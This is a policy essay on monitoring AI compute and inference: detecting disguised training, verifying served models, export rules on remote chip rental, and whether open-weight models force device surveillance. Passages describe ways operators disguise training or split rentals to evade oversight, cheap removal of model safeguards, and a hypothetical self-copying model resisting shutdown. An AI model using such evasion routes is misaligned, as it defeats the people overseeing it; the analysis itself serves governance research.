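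Governments could look for forbidden uses, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Ansari surveyed the technical options in two 2026 papers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms built into or around chips, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. *Beyond Training* rates 20 mechanisms for inference sold by commercial providers, and finds that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. That rating shows that companies use the technology, but not that it would withstand cheating.

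| Method | What it can show | What it exposes about users | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip readings and power meters | Whether chips are training a model | How busy the chips are, and when | Tests on real chips; simulations for whole data centres |
| Re-running sampled answers | Whether the declared model wrote them | The sampled prompts and answers | Public software, tested on fairly small models |
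| Secure hardware | Which model and code ran | Little, if the security holds | On sale, but not part of the main AI services |
| Mathematical proofs | Whether a stated model produced an answer | Nothing about the prompt | Research, far too slow for normal use |
| Screening requests | Signs of forbidden use | Prompts and answers | In commercial use |
| Retained logs | Who used a model, and how much | Identity and usage, often content too | In commercial use |

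### Telling training from inference

Training repeatedly updates a model's parameters and inference doesn't, so the two produce different patterns of power and memory use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software could already recognise training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators who disguised their work.

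Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine standard readings every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest methods of disguising training, which the software had not encountered before. The readings contain no prompts, training data or model parameters. But an owner who controls the computer could falsify them, so a regulator would need chips with tamper-proof reporting.

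An external sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Their attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28% to 69%. Such probes require physical access and probably a continuous presence on site, which is easier to arrange in one large data centre than in hundreds of small offices.

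A single power meter might be enough to detect training anywhere in a building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in power use, which repeats about once a second. In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one disguise often defeated it over five minutes, and in small training experiments that disguise required about two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. However, they had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm.

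*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a prototype for cases where the authority trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The authority sends test calculations to the chip and times them, since delays suggest the chip is busy with something else.

Governments could also make training impractical instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart propose allowing fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips, but only slow connections to the outside. The group could send out text but couldn't exchange data fast enough to train efficiently with other groups. Inspectors would need physical access but not the operator's code.

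All these methods support a limit on training while largely protecting users' privacy, because they don't identify which model is running or what people are asking it. For the same reason, they do little to contain a dangerous model. More detailed monitoring can quickly become intrusive. Many large models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and one of the mechanisms in *Beyond Training* would log these choices to show what kind of work a model is doing. But Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, reconstructed 91.2% of the tokens in short passages from the expert choices alone, so a regulator who collected such logs would in effect be collecting users' conversations.

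### Checking which model is running

An inspector can check a provider's claim about its model by repeating some of the work. But the same model may give different answers to the same prompt, partly because it chooses words with some randomness and partly because chips round numbers differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having the provider and the inspector use the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices. The inspector feeds the prompt and answer into a trusted copy of the model and compares each token in the answer with the one the copy would have chosen. With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens match. About 300 tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, a provider that had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model.

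The software is public, and an inspector can check a random sample instead of every answer. But the inspector needs a copy of the model and has to read the sampled conversations. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use a similar check to detect an attacker smuggling a model's parameters out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary answers. This would be useful for guarding a dangerous model that is kept private, although they tested only models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters.

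Neither check would reveal a second model whose answers the operator never declared. As a remedy, Scher and Thiergart propose requiring data centres to account for their chips' time, so that too little is left unexplained for a serious violation. They designed this for limits on training, and it would be harder to apply to inference, because a few unexplained chip-hours might be enough to run a dangerous model.

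Secure hardware could confirm which model ran without showing anyone the prompts. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that runs code in isolation and produces a signed record of what it ran. Google and Nvidia already sell this technology. But Ansari found that none of the four providers surveyed (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offered it in their ordinary AI services, and estimated that adding it would take two to three years.

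Zero-knowledge proofs would give the strongest privacy. They are mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer, and they reveal neither the prompt nor the model's parameters. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 23 days of preparation and another 18 days to prove.

Even with a perfect check, governments would still have to decide which models to approve. People constantly adapt open-weight models, and each new version might need approval before anyone could run it on monitored chips.

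### Screening requests and keeping logs

Providers can also use software to screen what users ask and what models answer. Amazon sells adjustable filters, Google lets customers set the strictness for several categories of harm, and OpenAI offers a free classifier. Anthropic applies its own rules and can slow, suspend or close an account. Screening can directly show what a person is trying to do, which the other methods mostly can't, but the software has to process the content of everyone's requests to find the few harmful ones.

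Logs let investigators examine past activity. All four providers already count the tokens in each request and link them to an account, so a rule about very large amounts of inference could use billing records without anyone reading the conversations. Investigating misuse usually requires more detail. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though some customers can opt out. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and it is still unclear whether privacy laws allow as much monitoring as enforcement would need.

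These measures work much better against customers than against operators. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 inference mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources. Against a state that runs models on its own servers, none is rated adequate and 17 are rated inadequate. The ratings are largely one person's judgement (a second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed on five), but the pattern makes sense because a provider's filters and logs cover only the models it runs.

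### What companies already do about misuse

AI companies already monitor inference for misuse, whether or not a model exceeds any compute threshold. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of users since February 2024. The networks' activities included scams, hacking, covert political influence and attempts by authoritarian governments to control their populations. OpenAI bans the accounts and shares some of what it learns with partners.

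Published cases show how much investigators can see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, partly through an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence campaign whose members asked ChatGPT to write code to automate social media log-ins and to polish their internal work reports, which discussed how they kept their operations secure.

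Companies also share information with each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a group in Cambodia, and that OpenAI then passed further evidence to other companies and the authorities. Sharing is useful because the people behind these operations may use several AI models and platforms, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes. It can also spread information about a user well beyond the company that collected it.

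The figure of 40 networks includes only misuse that OpenAI found and chose to report. It doesn't show how much the company missed, how many bans were mistaken or how many innocent users' conversations its staff read. Still, the cases show that a company can monitor the content of inference without a government lowering a threshold.

### When watching large clusters is enough

Barnett also gives an argument that monitoring can stay confined to large clusters. If dangerous amounts of inference require a lot of hardware, they may be possible only on large clusters, which governments would already monitor under a treaty. Governments would then have to monitor inference as well as training, but not at any additional sites.

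Whether this is right depends on how much work a dangerous use of AI would take. Sixteen H100s running a 100-billion-parameter model at half the chips' rated speed could process about 1.2 trillion tokens a year. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs billions of tokens to do a task that takes a skilled person a week. At one billion tokens per task, the cluster could do the work of about 25 people. The true number is probably lower, since many such tasks take more tokens and inference often uses chips less efficiently than training.

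The argument therefore holds best for dangers that require a large workforce. By this estimate, matching the output of 5,000 AI researchers would take at least 3,200 H100s. MIRI expects authorities to register a cluster of that size within about ten days, but the same cluster would have been far below the reporting threshold in the 2023 US order. Narrow monitoring in this case means watching clusters much smaller than those that train the leading models.

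The argument fails if one success is enough to do serious harm. The same 16 chips could run about 25,000 attempts a year at AISI's budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. Since copies of a model don't need to exchange data, someone could also spread the work over many small sites or rented machines. And less hardware may be needed over time, since newer models can solve some tasks with fewer tokens.

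Inference monitoring would also affect many people even if it were confined to large sites. Students and small firms that own no AI chips use models in those data centres, and a legal duty to screen requests would cover all of them. A duty to report only unusually heavy use would affect far fewer people, but it would miss someone who needed just one $10 attempt.

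## Rules on who may rent computing power

A company can train or run a large model on AI chips it rents over the internet. Until November 2026, US export controls depended mainly on where chips went and who received them. Now a data centre abroad may also need a licence because of who rents its chips. With this change, the government widened the controls without lowering an existing threshold.

### Why renting was not an export

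In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to US export rules. It reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau considered shipping a computer abroad or letting someone there download software to be an export, but a foreign customer who logged in to a remote machine received neither the computer nor the software.

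The distinction became much more important after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes Megaspeed, which built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology giants.

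*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that an exporter needed a licence to supply restricted chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't receive the chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a nearby data centre.

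### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed its first plan for monitoring rented computing power. The plan would mostly require US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

This duty had no compute threshold. It covered accounts for basic services such as processing and storage, including free trials, so it could have applied to a foreign student with a small website. Providers would also have had to find out which customers were foreign, so the checks would have affected Americans too.

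A second, much narrower duty in the same proposal would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The 2023 executive order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 FLOP for such models, but the proposal let the department set the technical conditions later.

The department hadn't issued a final version by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order, including its instruction to require training reports. The identity checks still had a legal basis, because they also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021 out of concern about foreign hackers using American cloud services.

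A government can start collecting information about small cloud customers to fight hacking and fraud or enforce sanctions, even if its AI policy concerns only the largest training runs. Once providers have these records, using them for AI policy as well takes little extra effort.

### The rule of November 2026

The bureau took a different approach in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which means that it already applies although the public can still comment on it. (Its text refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's official term.)

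The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A subsidiary in another country counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The bureau will decide on applications case by case.

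The amount is 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Their combined rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The table below compares that speed with two other cluster thresholds, also assuming 16-bit arithmetic.

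| Threshold | H100s | Rated speed (FLOP/s) | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, clusters that must register | Above 16 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 40 years |
| November 2026 rule, remote use by listed companies | Above about 760 | 7.5 × 10^17 | 10 months |
| 2023 executive order, clusters that owners had to report | About 101,000 | 10^20 | 2.3 days |

The 2023 order's threshold was about 133 times as high. If we assume 8-bit arithmetic instead, it was about 67 times as high.

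The 2023 order and the 2026 rule work differently, so calling the change a 133-fold lowering would be misleading. The 2023 order asked owners of very large clusters to report them, whoever used the machines. The 2026 rule exempts a data centre of any size if none of its customers come from the listed countries, but a centre with enough such customers needs permission, not just a report.

Buying 760 H100s would cost about $24 million at the price MIRI gives for 16, so an individual is very unlikely to reach the threshold. A company could still do serious work below it, since 750 H100s running at half speed could carry out a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, in roughly four months.

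The rule also covers inference. Its summary emphasises preventing companies from training advanced models, but its later explanation refers to computing power they could use for "training or running" them. The threshold is based on how much capacity the companies can use, whatever they do with it, so a data centre that only answers a Chinese chatbot's requests can exceed it. With a 100-billion-parameter model, 760 H100s at half speed could process about 59 trillion tokens a year, enough to do the work of about 1,200 people under the earlier assumption of one billion tokens for a week's work.

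Data centres that already served these companies on a large scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chip exports. Morrison Foerster warns that the bureau makes "contestable" claims about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other officials. This requirement doesn't depend on the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, so it can affect a Malaysian university with no Chinese customers. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas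 data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### What a provider has to find out

A data centre can fairly easily measure how many chips a customer uses, but establishing who ultimately controls the customer is harder. The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. A start-up registered in Singapore may have a local address and bank account but belong to a Chinese parent through several other companies.

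Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking about their customers. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very probably true, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate disregard of the facts. A careful supplier will therefore screen many customers who turn out to have no connection with China.

How many customers a provider must screen depends partly on whether the bureau applies the 12,000,000 TPP threshold to each customer or to all customers from the listed countries combined. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as capacity that a data centre provides to "companies" from those countries, which suggests a combined total. Wiley Rein's summary refers to capacity provided to "an entity", which suggests a separate total for each customer. If the totals are separate, a provider can concentrate on the few customers that rent hundreds of chips. If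 the total is combined, 100 customers renting eight H100s each would exceed the threshold, and the provider would need to know who owns fairly small firms.

The bureau also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as a single system. A provider with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites can't count them separately if listed companies use both. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing they provide to these companies separate from the rest.

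This should stop one provider from splitting a large contract between its own buildings. It is less clear what happens if a customer rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers. Each provider might see a customer below the threshold, and none would know about the other four. Training one model across the five sites would be difficult, but each site could run its own copy of a finished model without exchanging data with the others. The providers or the government would have to compare customer records to detect such a customer. The bureau could also lower the threshold, but the customer could then rent smaller blocks from more providers.

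Chinese developers may already have reasons to train models at home and run them on chips overseas. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis predicts they will do this more. That would fit a rule that exempts smaller blocks of rented capacity, since inference is easier than training to divide among them.

The duties also continue after the chips arrive. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers may need a licence if it later provides enough capacity to a listed company, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. An operator therefore has to keep checking its customers as they change owners or rent more chips.

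Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt because the bureau doesn't consider them a comparable threat to national security. The exemption covers a large commercial use of AI chips, but someone has to check that customers who claim it are running recommenders. Power and memory readings can distinguish training from inference, but they wouldn't confirm the claim, because companies train recommender systems too. A provider might have to rely on the customer's word and contracts, or look more closely at the customer's code and data.

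In practice, the rule's main targets are large companies from the listed countries and the foreign data centres that supply them. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis's figure of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, which suggests the contracts are very large. People who rent a few chips for a private project or use a chatbot are not targets. But to find out which customers the rule covers, a provider may still ask a small business who owns it.

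Some restrictions on renting apply to listed companies regardless of how much computing power they want. In November 2026, Malaysia advised its data centre operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

### Looser rules for some chips

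In January 2026, ten months before it restricted remote access, the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell some chips to China and began considering each application on its merits. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. The bureau expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year.

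The bureau's rule relaxed limits on selling chips but increased the monitoring of people who would use them remotely. The buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must list those connected with China and certain other countries. The receiving site must manage its customers' access for both training and inference. The rule also limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States, and it requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the chip's performance.

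It also kept a presumption of refusal for exports to companies headquartered in China that wanted the chips for sites outside China. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, where until November it could have rented them without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader set of controls. The Biden administration had issued that rule in its last days as the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different treatment for different groups of countries, and controlled exports of the parameters of some advanced models that their developers kept private. Chip companies and US allies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration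 said it wouldn't enforce the rule.

US policy therefore didn't move steadily towards wider monitoring. The government dropped a plan for worldwide licensing, relaxed its policy on some direct sales to China, and then extended its controls to remote use. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of expanding controls since 2022, despite "fits and starts".

Politics had a lot to do with the timing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the bureau normally drafts such rules itself. TechSpot reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of obstructing action on Megaspeed and chip exports. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule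 Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the end of "dangerous export control loopholes".

These officials wanted to stop companies from renting chips to get around limits on buying them, and none justified the change by pointing to better algorithms. Pressure to close this loophole can widen monitoring even if the compute needed for a dangerous model never falls, because a limit on ownership does little when renting is a good substitute.

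### Checking where chips are

Controls on renting also depend on knowing which data centres have the chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a study of chip tracking that Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen did for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

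The CSET researchers compared five kinds of location check: visits by inspectors, sending chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software, and automatic location systems. They wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspection and timing how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a trusted server met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, for example, failed because it was not secure enough.

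To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Timing signals detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as in-person inspections in every scenario. The result favours timing signals, which don't require inspectors to visit thousands of sites, though Feldgoise says they have serious limitations and inspections would still be useful for following up suspicious cases. He also says nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter. The researchers recommend that the bureau initially let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria.

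Location checks reveal much less about people than customer identity checks do, but they can't enforce the rule on remote access. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass every location check if it was supposed to be there, even if a Chinese company was renting it. A government that wants to control smuggling and renting needs to know both where chips are and who is renting them.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Feldgoise still called it "proposed" in the interview, published on 30 October 2026. The bill as introduced in 2025 uses the same main export categories as the November rule. These include chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about three-tenths that of an H100, even if they were designed for gaming. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, is covered because its TPP is about 5,300, but most gaming cards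 fall below the threshold.

Congress could still exempt consumer cards. If it didn't, someone outside the United States who bought a sufficiently powerful one could have a chip at home that helps its manufacturer check where it is. The check wouldn't show which models or games the owner was running, but it would be a form of endpoint surveillance, meaning monitoring on a person's own device, and it could apply to people who have nothing like a large training cluster. Gaming cards also tend to get faster with each generation, so the bill would cover more of them if the threshold stayed at 4,800.

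## Whether limits on open-weight and local AI require monitoring personal devices

Someone with a gaming graphics card at home can run any AI model that fits in the card's memory. No company handles the requests, so none can screen or log them. A government that wanted to limit what people do with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, might therefore have to monitor their computers. The need for monitoring depends on which models personal computers can run and whether the government could enforce its limits somewhere other than on those computers.

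### What people can run at home

Memory is the main limit on running AI models on personal devices. Developers usually store each of a model's parameters in 16 bits. Quantisation rounds the parameters to fewer bits. Rounding to four bits saves three-quarters of the memory and usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but rounding to two bits often reduces it substantially.

The two largest models in the table below are Beam, which the US start-up Reflection AI released in October 2026, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists Beam at 501 billion parameters, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. The figures leave out the extra memory a model needs to keep track of a long conversation.

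| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | Many laptops |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | A top gaming card with 32 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB | Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop with 128 GB, about $4,000 |
| 501 billion (Beam) | 1,002 GB | 501 GB | 251 GB | Apple's Mac Studio with 512 GB, about $9,500 |
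| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s, more than $500,000 |

These are 2025 prices, and a shortage of memory chips made such machines more expensive in early 2026.

A computer running Beam must hold all 501 billion of its parameters, but Beam uses only 23 billion at a time, so the computer reads only about 11.5 gigabytes for each token it writes. That Mac Studio can read 819 gigabytes a second, which allows at most about 70 tokens a second. Writing 50 million tokens, AISI's budget for one long hacking attempt, would take at least eight days. The owner could make perhaps 45 such attempts a year, compared with about 25,000 on sixteen H100s.

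Kimi K3 is too large for a typical home computer. Even at four bits per weight, it needs more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty would require an owner to register a cluster. Rounding the weights to three bits would reduce this to 1,050 gigabytes, below that threshold. Most people who want to use a model of this size have to rent the hardware, and the rental company can check who they are.

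The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the leading American one, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap may be wider in practice, because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

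Home computers are further behind, though nobody seems to have measured the gap systematically since August 2025. That month, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025 scored 53 on a general index of ability, just above the 52 that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer.

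A more recent forecast suggests a longer delay. In AI Engineer (2026), the speaker Ahmad Osman predicted that a model running on a 32-gigabyte gaming card will match GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models of mid-2026, by late 2027. He called the estimate conservative. GLM-5.2 was itself probably some months behind the frontier, which would make the total lag nearly two years. A lag of six months to two years therefore seems reasonable. A dangerous ability that first appeared in December 2026 might reach home computers between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, if somebody published a small model that had it.

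### Where a limit could act

A government could try to act at any of six points, and only one of them is on the user's own machine.

| Point of control | What the authority has to see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Models, test results and training data | Developers abroad, stolen models, abilities that others add later |
| Hosting and download | Files on public sites, and perhaps who downloads them | Existing copies, renamed versions, private file-sharing |
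| Hardware sales | Who buys powerful cards and computers | Machines already sold, and what any buyer runs |
| Operating system or chip | Files or activity on each machine | Older machines and altered software |
| Network traffic | The size, timing or content of transfers | Copies on portable drives, and anything that happens offline |
| The harmful act | Attacks, fraud, suspicious purchases | Preparation, and harm that nobody notices in time |

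Governments already test some models before release. The US standards agency NIST reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning software flaws into attacks. TechInformed gives 24% for GLM-5.2 and reports that K3 never achieved full control in 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. US and UK testers also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot has since released the model's parameters. The tests gave the two governments advance warning but no power to prevent the release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to give the US government that power. It would be hard to use against Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

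Developers can also leave dangerous material out of training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier explains that the company traced the model's growing hacking ability to security content in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the open release's training but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then gave the model the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and three attempts to write an attack that could run any code the attacker chose.

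A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds that K3 had solved 33.3% and that a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Hacking draws on general programming skill, so a developer probably can't remove much more hacking skill without making the model worse at its main job. Removal may work better for abilities that depend on specialised facts, such as how to grow a particular virus.

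Other people can also put the material back. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says in a joint report on Chinese models that removing the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, the company behind GLM, would cost a few thousand dollars in compute. Teaching a model material it never learned may cost more than stopping it from refusing, but the 90.5% version shows that the same base model can learn it.

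Companies that keep their models private can slow the spread of abilities by making distillation harder. Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began detecting bulk extraction and restricted the editing of conversation histories, a method people had used to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic said these and other measures reduced the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%. It banned tens of thousands of accounts. A company can monitor its customers closely in this way without monitoring their computers.

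Rules on hosting can make a model harder to find, but they can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Meta gave the first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted it on a file-sharing network. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to step in if a developer had shared a dangerous model with only a small group, but they would find it hard to confirm that nobody had copied it further. Users also adapt and rename models, so a host that searched for the original file would miss many versions derived from it.

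An authority can learn even less from hardware sales. People buy 32-gigabyte graphics cards to play games and high-memory Mac Studios to edit video, so a sales register would list many people who never run an AI model.

A chip could instead recognise forbidden work and slow it down. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved its speed, without reporting the owners to anyone. Nvidia soon mistakenly released a driver that disabled the limit on one card, and by May 2022 mining software could bypass the limit completely. Ethereum mining was also a single, repetitive calculation, whereas a card designed to block dangerous AI would have to distinguish it from harmless AI, including the AI that many games use to draw their images.

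Network monitoring could detect a model only while it is being downloaded, if at all, because the model can run offline afterwards. A 16-gigabyte model is smaller than many video games and takes about two minutes to download on a gigabit connection.

### The argument for monitoring devices

The argument for monitoring personal devices starts from those gaps. A published model can't be withdrawn, and among the millions of people who could run it, a few will want to do harm. Running it at home leaves no trace visible to outsiders. If a single use could cause a catastrophe, punishing the user afterwards is too late, so the authorities have to see the use itself. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari cites another researcher's conclusion that restricting access to open-weight models only moves the risk elsewhere unless governments also control hardware.

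The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Even if nearly everybody refrained, the few who didn't would destroy one city after another.

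Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from acting illegally, no effective global authority exists, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

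Bostrom lists four possible remedies: restricting the technology, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing and effective global governance. To show what extreme policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would check the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates it would cost less than 1% of world output. He does not recommend building the system, and warns that it could support a tyranny.

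The argument applies to AI only if a model would let one person cause enormous damage, runs on hardware many people own, and leaves no later step at which others could stop that person. Present open-weight models can do serious harm, but they seem to fall well short of the scale Bostrom meant. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The House committee reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026 reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

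The freedom tag also monitors people, because someone building a bomb does the dangerous part in a kitchen or garage. Even if an AI model supplies instructions for a weapon, a government can still monitor the materials and equipment the builder needs. Monitoring computers matters most when the whole attack takes place on them, or when the danger comes from the model itself.

Barnett considers a model that could copy itself to new machines and run without human help. He cites a RAND study of extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and damaging electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and doubts that even these would be enough to stop it. But most owners would want to know if such a model were hiding on their computer. Many already let antivirus software search their files, so governments might be able to have many computers scanned for such models without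 compelling anyone.

Compulsory monitoring would have to reach almost everyone. Suppose ten million people each own a machine that can run a dangerous model. Monitoring 99.9% of the machines would still miss 10,000, probably including those of the people who had tried hardest to avoid it. False alarms would be a problem too. If 100 of the owners intended harm, and the software caught 99% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, the police would receive 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones.

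### Device mandates in other fields

The nearest precedent is the dispute over client-side scanning, in which software on a phone or computer checks a user's files or messages, usually before they are encrypted. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a database of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to iCloud. Within weeks, researchers extracted the matching software and produced harmless images that it wrongly matched to other images. Apple postponed the plan in September and abandoned it in December 2022.

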